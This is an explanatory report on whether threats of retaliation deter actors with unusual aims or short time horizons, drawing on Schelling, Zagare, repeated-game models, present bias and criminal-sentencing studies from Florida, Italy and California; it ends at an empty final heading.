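# Whether threats of retaliation deter actors with unusual aims or little concern for the future

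## What must be true of an actor for a threat of retaliation to stop it?

Deterrence means preventing an act through fear of its consequences. A government that wants to stop a neighbour from invading, or a court that wants to stop people from stealing, can threaten to punish anyone who goes ahead. Political scientists call this deterrence by retaliation, or deterrence by punishment. The practice is as old as law and war, but most of the theory dates from after 1945. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) traces the theory to Bernard Brodie, who argued soon after Hiroshima that armed forces had until then existed mainly to win wars and would now have to prevent them. American strategists spent the next two decades working out how armed forces could do this.

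The actor in deterrence theorists' models wants to survive and prosper, cares almost as much about next year as this one, and picks whichever option it expects to turn out better. *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989) lists further assumptions that theorists usually make about a would-be aggressor, including that it takes risks for gain and faces no domestic constraints. This report calls such an actor the standard actor. Many real people and governments fit the description badly. A militant may hope to die, for example, or a minister may expect to leave office within months. Whether a threat can still stop them depends on which of these assumptions they don't fit.

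### Retaliation, denial and compellence

A bank can deter robbers with a vault they cannot open or with the threat of arrest afterwards. The vault is deterrence by denial, which makes an act unlikely to succeed, so there is little to gain from trying. The threat of arrest is deterrence by punishment. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling explains that a threat of pain needs a victim who can suffer or has something to lose, and the threatener has to know what that victim values. Direct force has no such requirements and works even on weeds and floods. Retaliation also doesn't physically stop an attack. Even if the United States carried out a threat to kill a hundred million people in the Soviet Union, that would not halt a Soviet attack. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) presents a formal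 model of the same distinction. Denial disrupts the aggressor's military forces, which raises the chance of defeating the aggression, while punishment damages what the aggressor's civilians value, so the aggressor loses more by attacking.

Deterrence also differs from making somebody do something, for which Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, coined the word "compellence". Someone can deter a driver from using a road by parking across it and waiting, which leaves the driver to decide whether to collide. To make the parked car move, the driver must get up so much speed that he can no longer stop, and the car's owner must see this in time to clear the road. A compellent threat therefore needs a deadline, and often the punishment has to begin before the target complies and continue until it does. Its demands are also vaguer, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves open how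 far. Schelling places a demand to stop something already under way, such as an occupation or a blockade, close to compellence. By that test, a government that tells a rival to abandon a half-built weapons programme is trying to compel it, even if its diplomats speak of deterrence.

### The basic condition

Suppose that an actor would gain *g* from some act, compared with its position if it left things as they are. It believes that retaliation would follow with probability *p*, after a delay of *t* years, and would cost it *c*, where *c* is the loss as the actor itself values it. Its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a cost or gain one year away is worth to it today. The actor holds back when

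*p* · δ^*t* · *c* > *g*

An actor stands to gain 10 from an act that has an even chance of provoking retaliation. The retaliation would come two years later and inflict a loss of 40. The units are arbitrary, since only the comparison matters. If the actor has an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 40 in two years is equivalent to a loss of 32.4 today. The even chance of retaliation halves this to 16.2, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the threat works. The table changes one feature of the actor at a time.

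| Actor | Weight of the threat today | Response to a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: *p* = 0.5, *c* = 40, δ = 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.81 × 40 = 16.2 | Holds back |
| Discounts heavily: δ = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.36 × 40 = 7.2 | Acts |
| Minds the loss less: *c* = 15 | 0.5 × 0.81 × 15 = 6.1 | Acts |
| Doubts the threat: *p* = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.81 × 40 = 6.5 | Acts |

The last three actors look much the same from outside, since each hears the threat and goes ahead, but different remedies would work on them. If the threatener could retaliate within one year instead of two, the threat would weigh 12 for the heavy discounter and would stop it. Faster retaliation would not stop the actor who minds the loss less, because even an immediate penalty would weigh only 7.5 at even odds. The threatener would have to raise that actor's estimate of *p* above 0.82 or threaten something else that it would hate to lose. For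 the doubter, an estimate of 0.31 would be enough.

Even certain retaliation will not deter a target that considers the loss too small. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* calls a threat "capable" when the target prefers the status quo to the outcome in which the threat is carried out, and shows that deterrence always fails without this. In the example, an actor that values the loss at 12 would act even if it were certain of retaliation two years later, because 0.81 × 12 is less than 10. Capability in this sense depends on what the target values, so a government with thousands of warheads may lack a capable threat against somebody who does not care about what they can destroy. By the same reasoning, an actor is undeterrable only with respect to a particular act and the threats available against it. The same person may be deterrable when the gain is smaller or when the threatener can threaten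 something the person values more.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, derives a similar condition from a small game. The target gets 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies the threat and escapes punishment, and −*X* if it defies the threat and is punished. If the probability of punishment is π, the expected payoff from defiance is (1 − π) − π*X*, which is negative when π exceeds 1/(1 + *X*). If *X* is 3, any chance of punishment above one in four deters the target. In Schelling's game punishment replaces the gain, whereas in the example above the actor keeps its gain and is punished later. The two conditions agree if punishment is immediate and *c* is the full difference in payoff between unpunished and punished defiance, 1 + *X*.

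Denial changes the other side of the inequality, the expected gain. If the act succeeds with probability *q*, the actor's expected gain is *q* · *g*, so defences that cut *q* below 72 per cent would stop the heavy discounter in the table even if the penalty stayed the same.

The condition so far assumes that an actor who holds back goes unpunished, and this assumption needs some defence. Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with the assurance "And if you stop I won't." Suppose the standard actor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of suffering the same blow even if it complies. Then defiance raises its risk only from 30 to 50 per cent, the threat weighs 6.5 instead of 16.2, and the actor goes ahead. Schelling's own example is surprise attack, where an enemy who believes that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.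 Assurances are hardest to give in compellence, where the target has to believe that giving in will not lead to further demands.

It also follows that *g* depends on how bearable the actor's present situation is. An actor whose position is deteriorating stands to gain more from upsetting the status quo, whatever the threat. Zagare complains that almost every empirical test of classical deterrence theory ignores the value of the status quo. This matters well beyond nuclear strategy, because making restraint more attractive can deter an actor just as making punishment worse can.

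### Unusual aims and irrationality

An actor can differ from the standard one in its aims or time preferences, or by making errors of belief or choice. Aims determine *g* and *c*. An actor determined to be first may have a *g* larger than any *c* a rival can impose. For a would-be martyr, *c* may even be negative, in which case the threat encourages the act. Time preferences determine δ. A short time horizon has an effect similar to that of a low δ, because a leader who expects to be gone in a year may disregard a penalty that would fall on his successor in two. Present bias, which gives extra weight to the immediate moment, is a further complication. An actor that errs may misjudge *p* or *c*, or may make the comparison correctly and then fail to act on it.

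Zagare and Kilgour distinguish two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality requires a decision-maker to see the situation accurately, survey the options and weigh them coolly. Instrumental rationality requires only that an actor have consistent preferences and choose what it believes will lead to the outcome it prefers. Martyrs and people who care little about the future both meet this second standard, because it applies whatever an actor's aims are. An actor can also meet it while badly informed, so only some errors breach it. A ruler who acts sensibly on a false report, for example, falls short only of procedural rationality. Schelling imagines a penalty that deters burglars who steal for money but is the wrong size to deter burglars who steal for fun, even though the latter need not have miscalculated anything.

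Some philosophers require more of rationality than this. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) describes the view that a rational agent cannot have senseless and destructive revenge among its ends, however efficiently it pursues it. Calling an apocalyptic sect irrational on these grounds would not affect whether a threat stops it, because *c* would be the same. Consistency matters more. If an actor pursues strange aims steadily, an adversary can learn what it values and perhaps threaten that, which isn't possible with an actor that chooses erratically. Whether leaders with a reputation for madness chose erratically is disputed.

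An actor who doesn't understand a threat is easy to confuse with one who understands it but accepts the losses. Schelling's example of a man whom threats could not influence is Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who clashed with Britain over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in the early 1950s. Western diplomats explained how his obstinacy would hurt Iran, while he wore pajamas and, by some reports, wept. Schelling suggests that he may not have understood, and compares the effort to threatening a puppy. The evidence for this is weak, because a man who understood perfectly well but cared more about controlling the oil than about the losses might have looked the same to the diplomats.

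### Would the threatener carry it out?

Everything above takes *p*, the target's estimate of the chance of retaliation, as given. For *p* to be high, the target must believe that the threatener would carry out the threat. This belief is hardest to create under mutual assured destruction, where each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The harm from retaliation, *c*, is then as large as it can be. But once deterrence has failed and the missiles have landed, retaliation would kill millions, bring nobody back, and perhaps draw a second salvo. If the victim cares above all about survival, Kroon observes, retaliating would worsen its own prospects, and it is hard to see how a rational agent could sincerely intend that in advance. A target that follows the same reasoning will set *p* near zero, and then the size of *c* hardly matters.

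Zagare traces the problem to the game of Chicken, which strategists commonly used to model nuclear rivalry. Each state either cooperates or defects. On a scale from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 4 and the other 2. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to cooperate does better by defecting. To explain the long Cold War peace with these payoffs, theorists had to suppose that leaders were rational when deterred and irrational when threatening mutual ruin.

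Schelling's ways of making a threat believable mostly change the threatener's circumstances rather than the payoffs. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy does not have to judge whether it would prefer to. Similarly, Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, where evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult. A reputation for fanaticism would also make a threat believable. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist walks safely past the London police with his hand on a detonator because they believe he would use it. Schelling doubts that a government with a duty to appear responsible could keep up such an act for long.

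Schelling's more original answer is the threat that leaves something to chance. A crisis can turn into a suicidal war through a false alarm, a panic or a commander's mistake, even if nobody decides to start one. An aggressor who starts a crisis raises that risk for both sides, and the victim's preference for restraint cannot wholly remove it. The risk doesn't have to be large. Under Schelling's formula, a chance just above one in twenty is enough to deter a target that would lose nineteen times as much from war as it could gain from unpunished defiance.

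Threatening a small risk of war, rather than certain war, also reduces the threatener's expected loss if the adversary has unusual aims and cannot be deterred. Schelling lets *P* be the probability that the threat fails regardless, for instance because this adversary has quite different preferences, and π the probability that punishment follows if it fails. If the threatener gains 1 from success and loses *Y* from carrying out the punishment, the threat is worth 1 − *P* − *P*π*Y*, against 0 for making no threat. If *P* is 0.1 and *Y* is 100, a threat of certain war is worth −9.1, while a one-in-twenty risk of war is worth 0.4. If *P* rises to 0.2 and ordinary adversaries still need a one-in-twenty risk to deter them, the same threat is worth −0.2 and any larger one is worse. A fairly modest share of undeterrable adversaries is therefore enough to make every available threat worse than making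 none.

Zagare drops the assumption that both sides always rank conflict last. In his perfect deterrence theory, a threat is credible only if the threatener would rationally carry it out, which means it must prefer conflict to conceding. He takes this test from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who required rational choices at every decision point, including those that play never reaches. In a typical model, a challenger first makes a demand or leaves things alone. If it makes a demand, the defender resists or concedes. If the defender resists, the challenger holds firm or backs down. Analysts solve the game by working backward from the last decision.

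If the challenger and the defender would both rather yield than fight, the challenger would back down at the last step. The defender can therefore safely resist, and the challenger, foreseeing this, makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds even though the defender's threat is not credible in Zagare's sense. If the challenger instead prefers conflict to backing down, and the defender's preferences stay the same, the defender would concede, so the challenger makes its demand.

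This removes the contradiction, and *Explaining the Long Peace* uses this kind of game theory to argue against Field's 2014 claim that deterrence works because people are not entirely rational. But if retaliation really would be the worst outcome for the defender, its threat to retaliate is still not credible, and peace has to depend on the challenger being reluctant to fight or content with the way things are. *Double deterrence* (Zagare 2023), written for a project supporting the US military's Strategic Command, applies the approach to a defender facing two challengers. Zagare and Kilgour think their models could be modified to cover armed groups and even individuals.

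A fully credible threat can still fail, and this case is the most relevant to actors with unusual aims. The defender would rather fight than concede, and the challenger knows it. But the challenger also prefers conflict to the status quo, so it makes its demand and holds firm when the defender resists. Cutting off its own retreat would not help the defender, because the challenger already expects retaliation.

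## How much does discounting the future weaken a threat?

A threat that its target fully believes can still fail because the harm would come too late to matter much. For the actor in the earlier table with a discount factor of 0.6, a loss of 40 two years away weighed only 14.4, before allowing for the chance that it would never come. Many punishments, such as prison sentences and trade sanctions, also last for years, so a threatener has to decide how long the punishment should last as well as how soon it should start.

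The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the formula behind the earlier table in 1937. It applies the same factor δ for every year of delay. For a punishment that lasts for years, it discounts each year's loss separately and adds up the results. If a person's annual discount rate is ρ, then δ is 1/(1 + ρ), so a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5 per cent and a factor of 0.5 to a rate of 100 per cent. Frederick, Loewenstein and O’Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount that Samuelson himself thought the formula's assumption arbitrary, and that economists adopted it largely because it was simple and resembled the formula for compound interest.

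### Why longer punishments add little

Suppose a government faces sanctions that would cost it 10 a year, starting immediately. The table shows their total present value for three discount factors. The middle factor, 0.74, is close to what economists have estimated for convicted offenders.

| Discount factor | 5 years of sanctions | 20 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 | 128 | 200 |
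| 0.74 | 30 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

The total for *n* years is 10(1 − δ^*n*)/(1 − δ), which can never exceed 10/(1 − δ). For a government with a factor of 0.5, this limit is 20, and the total reaches 19 after five years. Fifteen more years of sanctions would add less than 1. Doubling the sanctions to 20 a year for five years would bring the total to 39, which the milder sanctions could never reach, however long they lasted. For the patient government, with a factor of 0.95, lengthening the sanctions from five years to twenty nearly triples the total.

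Delay weakens a threat more when the target is impatient. If the sanctions began a year late, they would lose half their weight for the government with a discount factor of 0.5, but only a twentieth for the government with a factor of 0.95. Someone threatening an impatient target therefore gains more from making the punishment harsher or quicker than from making it longer.

A person can have a low δ without being reckless. Frederick and colleagues separate time preference, a preference for having good things sooner, from other reasons for caring less about later consequences, such as the chance of not being alive for them. In 1834 the economist John Rae observed that sailors, soldiers and Europeans living in unhealthy climates were spendthrifts, and that the Europeans became frugal when they moved somewhere safer. Time preference and the chance of survival multiply, so a person whose time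 preference alone would give a δ of 0.95, but who expects only a 53 per cent chance of surviving the year, will act as if δ were about 0.5.

We should also be cautious about relying on a single estimate of δ. Frederick and colleagues found enormous variation in measured discount rates, both between and within studies. They attribute this partly to differences in method and partly to the assumption that a person applies one rate to everything. Someone who prefers $100 today to $150 next year may still worry a great deal about going to prison next year.

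### Retaliation that never ends

Much deterrence takes place between parties who will keep dealing with each other, so the punishment for cheating is the loss of future cooperation. Game theorists study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, two states might agree to limit their weapons, and then each chooses every year whether to comply or cheat. Each gets *R* = 3 if both comply and *P* = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets *T* = 5 and the other gets *S* = 0. In any single year, a state does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

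Now suppose that each state complies until the other cheats and then cheats for ever, a strategy known as the grim trigger. A state that always complies gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) today. A state that cheats gets *T* this year and *P* in every later year, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A cheater gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later year, and at δ = 0.5 the discounted value of those losses adds up to 2.

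The threshold also depends on the terms of the agreement. If one state gets only 2 a year from mutual compliance, perhaps because the other negotiated a better deal, its threshold rises to 3/4. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Fearon (1998) argues that the state with the worse half of a lopsided agreement is generally more tempted to renege, unless it would suffer badly without any agreement. Better terms can therefore make restraint more attractive to an impatient rival.

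Each state must also consider how patient the other is. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, works out when grim-trigger strategies remain an equilibrium if neither player knows the other's discount factor. For example, a state with a factor of 0.6 passes the threshold and will comply if it is sure that its rival will. But if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to cheat in the first year, it does better by cheating too, because complying while the rival cheats would leave it with 0 that year instead of 1. Two states that are both patient enough to cooperate may therefore fail to, because each suspects that the other is not.

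People may not make such calculations at all. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had students and online workers play against a computer that the players knew would follow the grim trigger. In this experiment δ was the probability that the game would continue for another round. A player got 120 for defecting while the computer cooperated, 75 for mutual cooperation and 30 for mutual defection, which again gives a threshold of 0.5. Players therefore did best by always cooperating when δ was above 0.5 and never cooperating when it was below. Only 1 to 3 per cent did this throughout.

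Most players did respond to the probability, though. Among students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. But about half the players cooperated at least once after having cheated, when this could no longer restore the computer's cooperation, and many seemed to guess which round would be the last and cheat in it. These people were playing for money against a machine, and ministers with advisers may do better. The results suggest that a threat just strong enough to pass the threshold will fail fairly often, and that a threatener should aim well above it.

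The players who gambled on the last round had noticed a real weakness in threats of retaliation. If two states both know which year will be their last together, neither can punish cheating in that year, so both will cheat. Knowing this, neither has a reason to comply in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fearon gives this result little weight because it can disappear if the states are merely unsure about the date. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) avoids it by assuming that each player follows the trigger rule equally faithfully in every round. A player then cannot save its cheating for the end, so cooperation can survive even when everybody knows the end date.

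### Speed as a substitute for patience

The calculation above uses a yearly discount factor, on the assumption that a state can cheat for a year before the other responds. If inspectors discover cheating sooner, the relevant discount factor is the one for the shorter interval. A state with a yearly factor of 0.25 is extremely impatient and falls below the threshold of 0.5 when inspections are annual. With monthly inspections, its factor between one inspection and the next is the twelfth root of 0.25, or about 0.89, which is well above the threshold. Any delay of less than six months would keep this state's factor above 0.5.

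In Fearon's model, too, whether an agreement is enforceable depends on the discount rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect and answer a violation, so halving that time helps exactly as much as halving the discount rate. This is encouraging for anyone who has to deter an impatient government, because it is easier to speed up inspections than to make a government care more about the future.

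However, the calculation assumes that the gains from cheating arrive gradually. Suppose the payoffs in the example are monthly, so the impatient state gains 2 from a month of cheating and loses 2 in every later month. The later losses are worth about 16 today, so it complies. But if it could seize a full year's gains of 24 in the first month, it would cheat, even though inspectors would catch it just as quickly. Fast detection is therefore much more useful against a state that exceeds a limit on its forces by a few tanks a week than against one that needs only a few weeks to finish a decisive weapon.

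### When the punishment comes before the prize

In all these examples the actor gains immediately and is punished later. Weapons programmes often reverse this order, since they take years to deliver anything and rivals can punish the actor in the meantime.

Consider a project with a 40 per cent chance of paying 100 after three years. Otherwise, rivals discover it and impose a loss of 20 after one year. For an actor with an annual discount factor of 0.95, the prize is worth 0.4 × 100 × 0.95³, or 34.3, and the punishment counts as a loss of 0.6 × 20 × 0.95, or 11.4. The actor goes ahead because the project is worth about 23. For an actor with a factor of 0.5, the prize is worth 5 and the punishment counts as a loss of 6. This actor stays out because the project is worth −1, as would any actor with a factor below about 0.55.

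Impatience helps the threatener here because discounting shrinks the distant prize more than the nearer punishment. If the prize is *s* years away and the punishment *t* years away, discounting multiplies the weight of the punishment relative to the prize by δ^(*t* − *s*). In the example, the punishment comes two years before the prize (*t* − *s* = −2), so the multiple is 4 for the actor with δ = 0.5 but only about 1.1 for the actor with δ = 0.95.

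The result reverses if the prize is one year away. With the same odds and payoffs, the project is then worth 20 − 6, or +14, to the impatient actor, which goes ahead. In some cases, the threat deters only the patient actor. If the prize is one year away and the punishment is a loss of 80 after three years, the project is worth −3 to the patient actor and +14 to the impatient one.

Short sight should make a government reluctant to begin long and risky projects if punishment would come early, so a short-sighted government is not always hard to deter. The same government may be very hard to stop if it inherits a project that is a year from completion, which gives rivals a reason to make their threats at the start. However, a leader may benefit from the project long before it is finished, for example by gaining popularity at home from announcing it. Part of the prize is then immediate, and an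 impatient leader may begin after all.

### Present bias

Under Samuelson's formula, an actor that decides in advance to comply will still want to comply when the time comes, unless it learns something new, because moving every payoff a year closer multiplies them all by the same amount. But people often plan to save, diet or keep a promise, and then change their minds when tempted. Present bias has this effect, and the quasi-hyperbolic model is economists' simplest way to represent it. An immediate payoff counts in full, but a payoff *k* years away is multiplied by β · δ^*k*, where β is a number below 1 that reduces every future payoff by the same proportion.

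Suppose a government could gain 10 next year by violating an agreement, and would face a penalty of 16 a year after the violation. Its δ is 0.95 and its β is 0.6.

| | A year in advance | When the chance arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the gain | 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 = 5.7 | 10 |
| Weight of the penalty | 0.6 × 0.95² × 16 = 8.7 | 0.6 × 0.95 × 16 = 9.1 |
| Preferred choice | Comply | Violate |

The government sincerely intends to comply but later violates the agreement, even though the gain and the penalty are the same as before. A rival might conclude that it had been lying. A government with a constant discount factor of 0.57 and no present bias would commit the same violation, but it would have planned to all along, because it would judge the gain to outweigh the penalty even a year in advance.

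The difference matters because a government that expects to be tempted may welcome restrictions on itself. For example, it might agree to dismantle equipment so that any violation would take a year of visible preparation. If it later considered cheating, the gain would be a year away and the penalty two years away, as in the table's first column, so it would comply. A government that had planned to cheat from the start would have good reason to refuse such restrictions.

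Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, brought this model into political science, where scholars had mostly used constant discounting without much thought. They applied it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and showed that cooperation is harder than Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who made the game famous in the 1980s, had suggested. Under the grim trigger, the gain from cheating is immediate and counts in full, while β reduces all the later losses, so the threshold becomes (*T* − *R*)/[(*T* − *R*) + β(*R* − *P*)]. With the earlier payoffs and a β of 0.6, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

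The effect of present bias depends on the form of retaliation. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner’s dilemma* (2025) reports that present bias makes cooperation harder to sustain through forgiving strategies, such as tit-for-tat, but has no significant effect under the grim trigger. The grim trigger result is consistent with the higher threshold if actors are otherwise patient. Take a state with a δ of 0.95 and a β of 0.6. Under the grim trigger, cheating gains it 2 now but brings later losses that weigh about 23, so it complies. Under tit-for-tat, each side copies the other's last move, so a state can cheat once, comply during a year of retaliation and then return to cooperation. It loses 3 next year, but that loss weighs only 1.7 now, so it cheats. Without present bias, the same loss would weigh 2.9 and the state would comply.

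Brief and proportionate retaliation is therefore a weak threat against a present-biased actor. Permanent retaliation is a much stronger threat, but a government with imperfect intelligence could end cooperation for good over a single false alarm.

The evidence for present bias is mixed. *Interpreting Time Horizon Effects in Inter-Temporal Choice* (2012) compares several experimental designs, using real money and two representative samples. The most common design produced the familiar pattern of discount rates falling as the delay grows, but others produced constant or even rising rates. Rubinstein (2003), in *Economics and Psychology*, argues that the kind of experiment used to refute constant discounting can just as easily refute hyperbolic discounting. Acland (2025), in *Time-Horizon and Timescale Effects in the Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Model*, finds that part of the measured effect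 arises because researchers fit a model with a sudden drop after the present to people whose discounting declines smoothly. Applying a laboratory estimate of β to a cabinet's decisions would therefore be rash.

Streich and Levy also review findings that are more favourable to deterrence. People tend to discount losses less than gains, and large payoffs less than small ones. Governments mostly threaten large losses, whereas experimenters usually offer small sums of money. If the pattern holds for such threats, estimates from these experiments will exaggerate how much delay weakens a threatened punishment.

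### What very patient actors will put up with

In the repeated game, a more patient state is easier to hold to an agreement. But two states have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it, and Fearon argues that patience makes this harder. In his model, each of two states prefers a different deal, though both would rather have either deal than none. They hold out until one gives in, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms. The more a state cares about the future, the more it values getting the deal it prefers, because it expects to live with the terms for a long time. It also minds waiting less, because an agreement next year is nearly as good to it as one today.

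In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 a year and the worse one 0, and each state loses 5 a year until they agree. If they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, the expected wait in the least efficient equilibrium is one year. By the same formula, the expected wait at a discount rate of 2 per cent would be five years. States that are nearly certain to keep an agreement may therefore take years to reach one.

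Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions only in 1967, when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. These cases show that bargaining is a serious obstacle, but not that it is a bigger one than cheating. Fearon points out that governments rarely negotiate seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable, so there are few negotiations to study where enforcement problems are worst. The result also depends on the model, since bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement when states know each other's interests and can offer any compromise they like.

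A patient rival may therefore be easy to deter from crossing a line that both sides already accept, but hard to force back to a new one. A government that imposes sanctions to make such a rival give something up can expect it to hold out, particularly if the sanctions hurt the rival less than they hurt the government.

Extreme patience can make a threat ineffective. Suppose an actor expects a prize, such as control of a homeland, to bring it a benefit of 1 a year for ever. The prize is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 20 at a discount factor of 0.95, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A threat of a single loss of 500 would deter the actor at 0.99 but not at 0.999. As δ approaches 1, the value of the prize eventually exceeds any finite loss. Nationalist and religious movements may come close to this if their members count the benefits to every later generation as their own. Their willingness to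 suffer can look like indifference to loss, when they may be weighing the loss against benefits over a very long future.

Threats may still deter such an actor. A permanent loss of 2 a year would outweigh a permanent gain of 1 a year at any discount factor, and delaying the start of the loss by a few years would hardly weaken the threat to this actor. Deterrence also depends on how sure the actor is that the prize will last. If the actor with a discount factor of 0.999 came to believe that it had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the homeland for good, the prize would be worth only about 91 to it, and the threat of a single loss of 500 would deter it.

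## What do studies of criminal punishment show about impatient people?

Criminal justice offers the most direct evidence on how impatient people respond to threats of punishment, since many offenders give little weight to the future and police records show who offended after a penalty changed. However, legislators often lengthen sentences because crime is rising, and judges give longer ones to people they expect to offend again. Simply comparing long and short sentences can therefore make harsh punishment look useless even when it deters. The best studies compare similar people who face different punishments for reasons unrelated to how likely they are to offend.

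### The eighteenth birthday in Florida

In Florida, someone who commits a burglary the day before turning 18 normally goes to juvenile court, while the same burglary a day later would lead to adult court. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) estimates that this change raises the expected stay in custody after an arrest from 63 days to 207. Other influences on crime, such as wages and schooling, change more gradually, so any sudden drop in offending at 18 should be due to the threat of harsher punishment.

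The study followed 64,073 people with at least one arrest before the age of 17. For each week after their seventeenth birthday, it measured the share of those not yet rearrested who were arrested for a serious crime such as robbery, burglary or theft. Offending fell by about 2 per cent at 18 (0.018 in log-odds), which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The data rule out falls of 11 per cent or more.

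Police might have let 17-year-olds off more often, which would hide a larger fall. Lee and McCrary think this unlikely, because they counted only serious crimes against victims and everyone in the sample already had an arrest record. Property and violent crime also showed the same pattern.

To see what this implies about patience, they modelled a person who meets a criminal opportunity every day and weighs the gain against the risk of custody. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the model predicts that the odds of offending will fall by more than 90 per cent when the person turns 18. To bring the predicted fall down to 11 per cent, they had to lower the discount factor to 0.71 a day. At that rate, a day in jail a week from now would count for less than a tenth as much as a day in jail today. With looser assumptions about criminal opportunities, their central estimate rules out yearly factors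 above 0.022, although the margin of error allows higher ones.

In the model, sentences 10 per cent longer would reduce these young offenders' crime by at most 1.3 per cent (an elasticity of −0.13), whatever their discount factor. This limit assumes that lucrative opportunities for crime are rarer than poor ones.

Impatience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These stays in custody last months, and a yearly discount factor of 0.74, for example, barely reduces the weight of a loss a few months away. For someone with that factor, the threat would still roughly triple at age 18. Even with a factor of 0.022, it would grow by more than 70 per cent.

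Many teenagers may never have thought about the change, or may have expected to escape arrest. Lee and McCrary put the chance of arrest for a serious crime at about 8 per cent, and concede that offenders may greatly underestimate both the risk and the punishment. Few teenagers may also have been close enough to being deterred for the extra months to change their minds. In the basic condition for deterrence, a low *p* or a large *g* could produce the same result as a low δ.

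### The Italian pardon

In July 2006, the Italian parliament passed a collective pardon to relieve overcrowded prisons. Within weeks, more than 20,000 inmates went free, over a third of the prison population. The pardon covered people with less than three years left to serve, except those convicted of certain crimes, such as terrorism. Anyone who reoffended within five years and received a new sentence of more than two years would also have to serve the time the pardon had cancelled.

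Suppose two inmates each received four years for the same crime, and one had 30 months left while the other had six. If both later committed a crime that carried three years, the first would face five and a half years in prison and the second three and a half. The difference arises only because they entered prison at different times.

The economists Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova used these differences in a 2009 study and found that the threat of a longer sentence did deter reoffending. As Lee and McCrary report the results, a 10 per cent increase in the expected sentence reduced reoffending by about 7.4 per cent in the first seven months after release and about 4.5 per cent over twelve months (elasticities of −0.74 and −0.45). These effects are several times the largest that the Florida study allows. The Italian estimates depend on the assumption that inmates who entered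 prison earlier and those who entered later were equally inclined to reoffend.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, used the same pardon to measure patience. They followed the released inmates for 17 months, during which about 22 per cent reoffended. From how quickly the deterrent effect of extra years declined, they estimated an average yearly discount factor of 0.74. (That this matches the size of the seven-month elasticity is a coincidence.)

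At that factor, doubling a five-year sentence adds only 22 per cent to its weight, and doubling a ten-year sentence adds 5 per cent. For someone with a factor of 0.95, the increases would be 77 and 60 per cent. At the lower factor, most of the deterrence therefore comes from the first few years in prison, and the first three years of a ten-year sentence carry more than 60 per cent of its weight.

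The estimate varied widely between groups, from 0.66 for immigrants and 0.70 for drug offenders to 0.92 for people who had organised prostitution and 0.99 for the well educated. The last figure may be based on few people, since only 3 per cent of the sample had completed secondary school. Given these differences, adding years to an already long sentence would probably deter organisers of prostitution much more than drug offenders.

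Impatience may not be the only reason later years deter less. Someone may lose a job and a marriage in the first year of prison, leaving less to lose in the fifth, and some prisoners get used to prison life. Early years would then matter most even to a patient person. Legislators would still gain little by lengthening long sentences, but the true discount factor would be higher than 0.74.

### Why the estimates differ

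California's three-strikes law seems at first to support the Florida result. The original law, which took effect in 1994, imposed 25 years to life for a third felony of any kind on people with two earlier convictions for serious or violent felonies. Lee and McCrary describe a 2007 study by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, who compared people with two such convictions to people who had been tried twice for such crimes but convicted only once. The law raised the expected sentence from about 60 months to at least 260, and offending fell by about 20 per cent, so the elasticity of offending with respect to sentence length was only about −0.07.

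But for someone with a discount factor of 0.74, raising a sentence from 60 months to 260 makes it only about 28 per cent worse. A 20 per cent fall in offending would be a strong response to that increase. The weak effect in California may therefore be compatible with the much stronger effect in Italy, because most of the extra years in California were too far in the future to matter.

This doesn't explain Florida, where the extra punishment was only months away. A more likely reason is that the Italians knew more about the threat they faced. They were 38 years old on average, had just left prison early, and had good reason to learn the conditions of their release. The Florida group were teenagers who had to notice that the law treated them differently after a birthday. Some probably knew, since police warn young people about adult courts, but they may not have thought about it before a burglary.

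### Swift, certain and mild punishment

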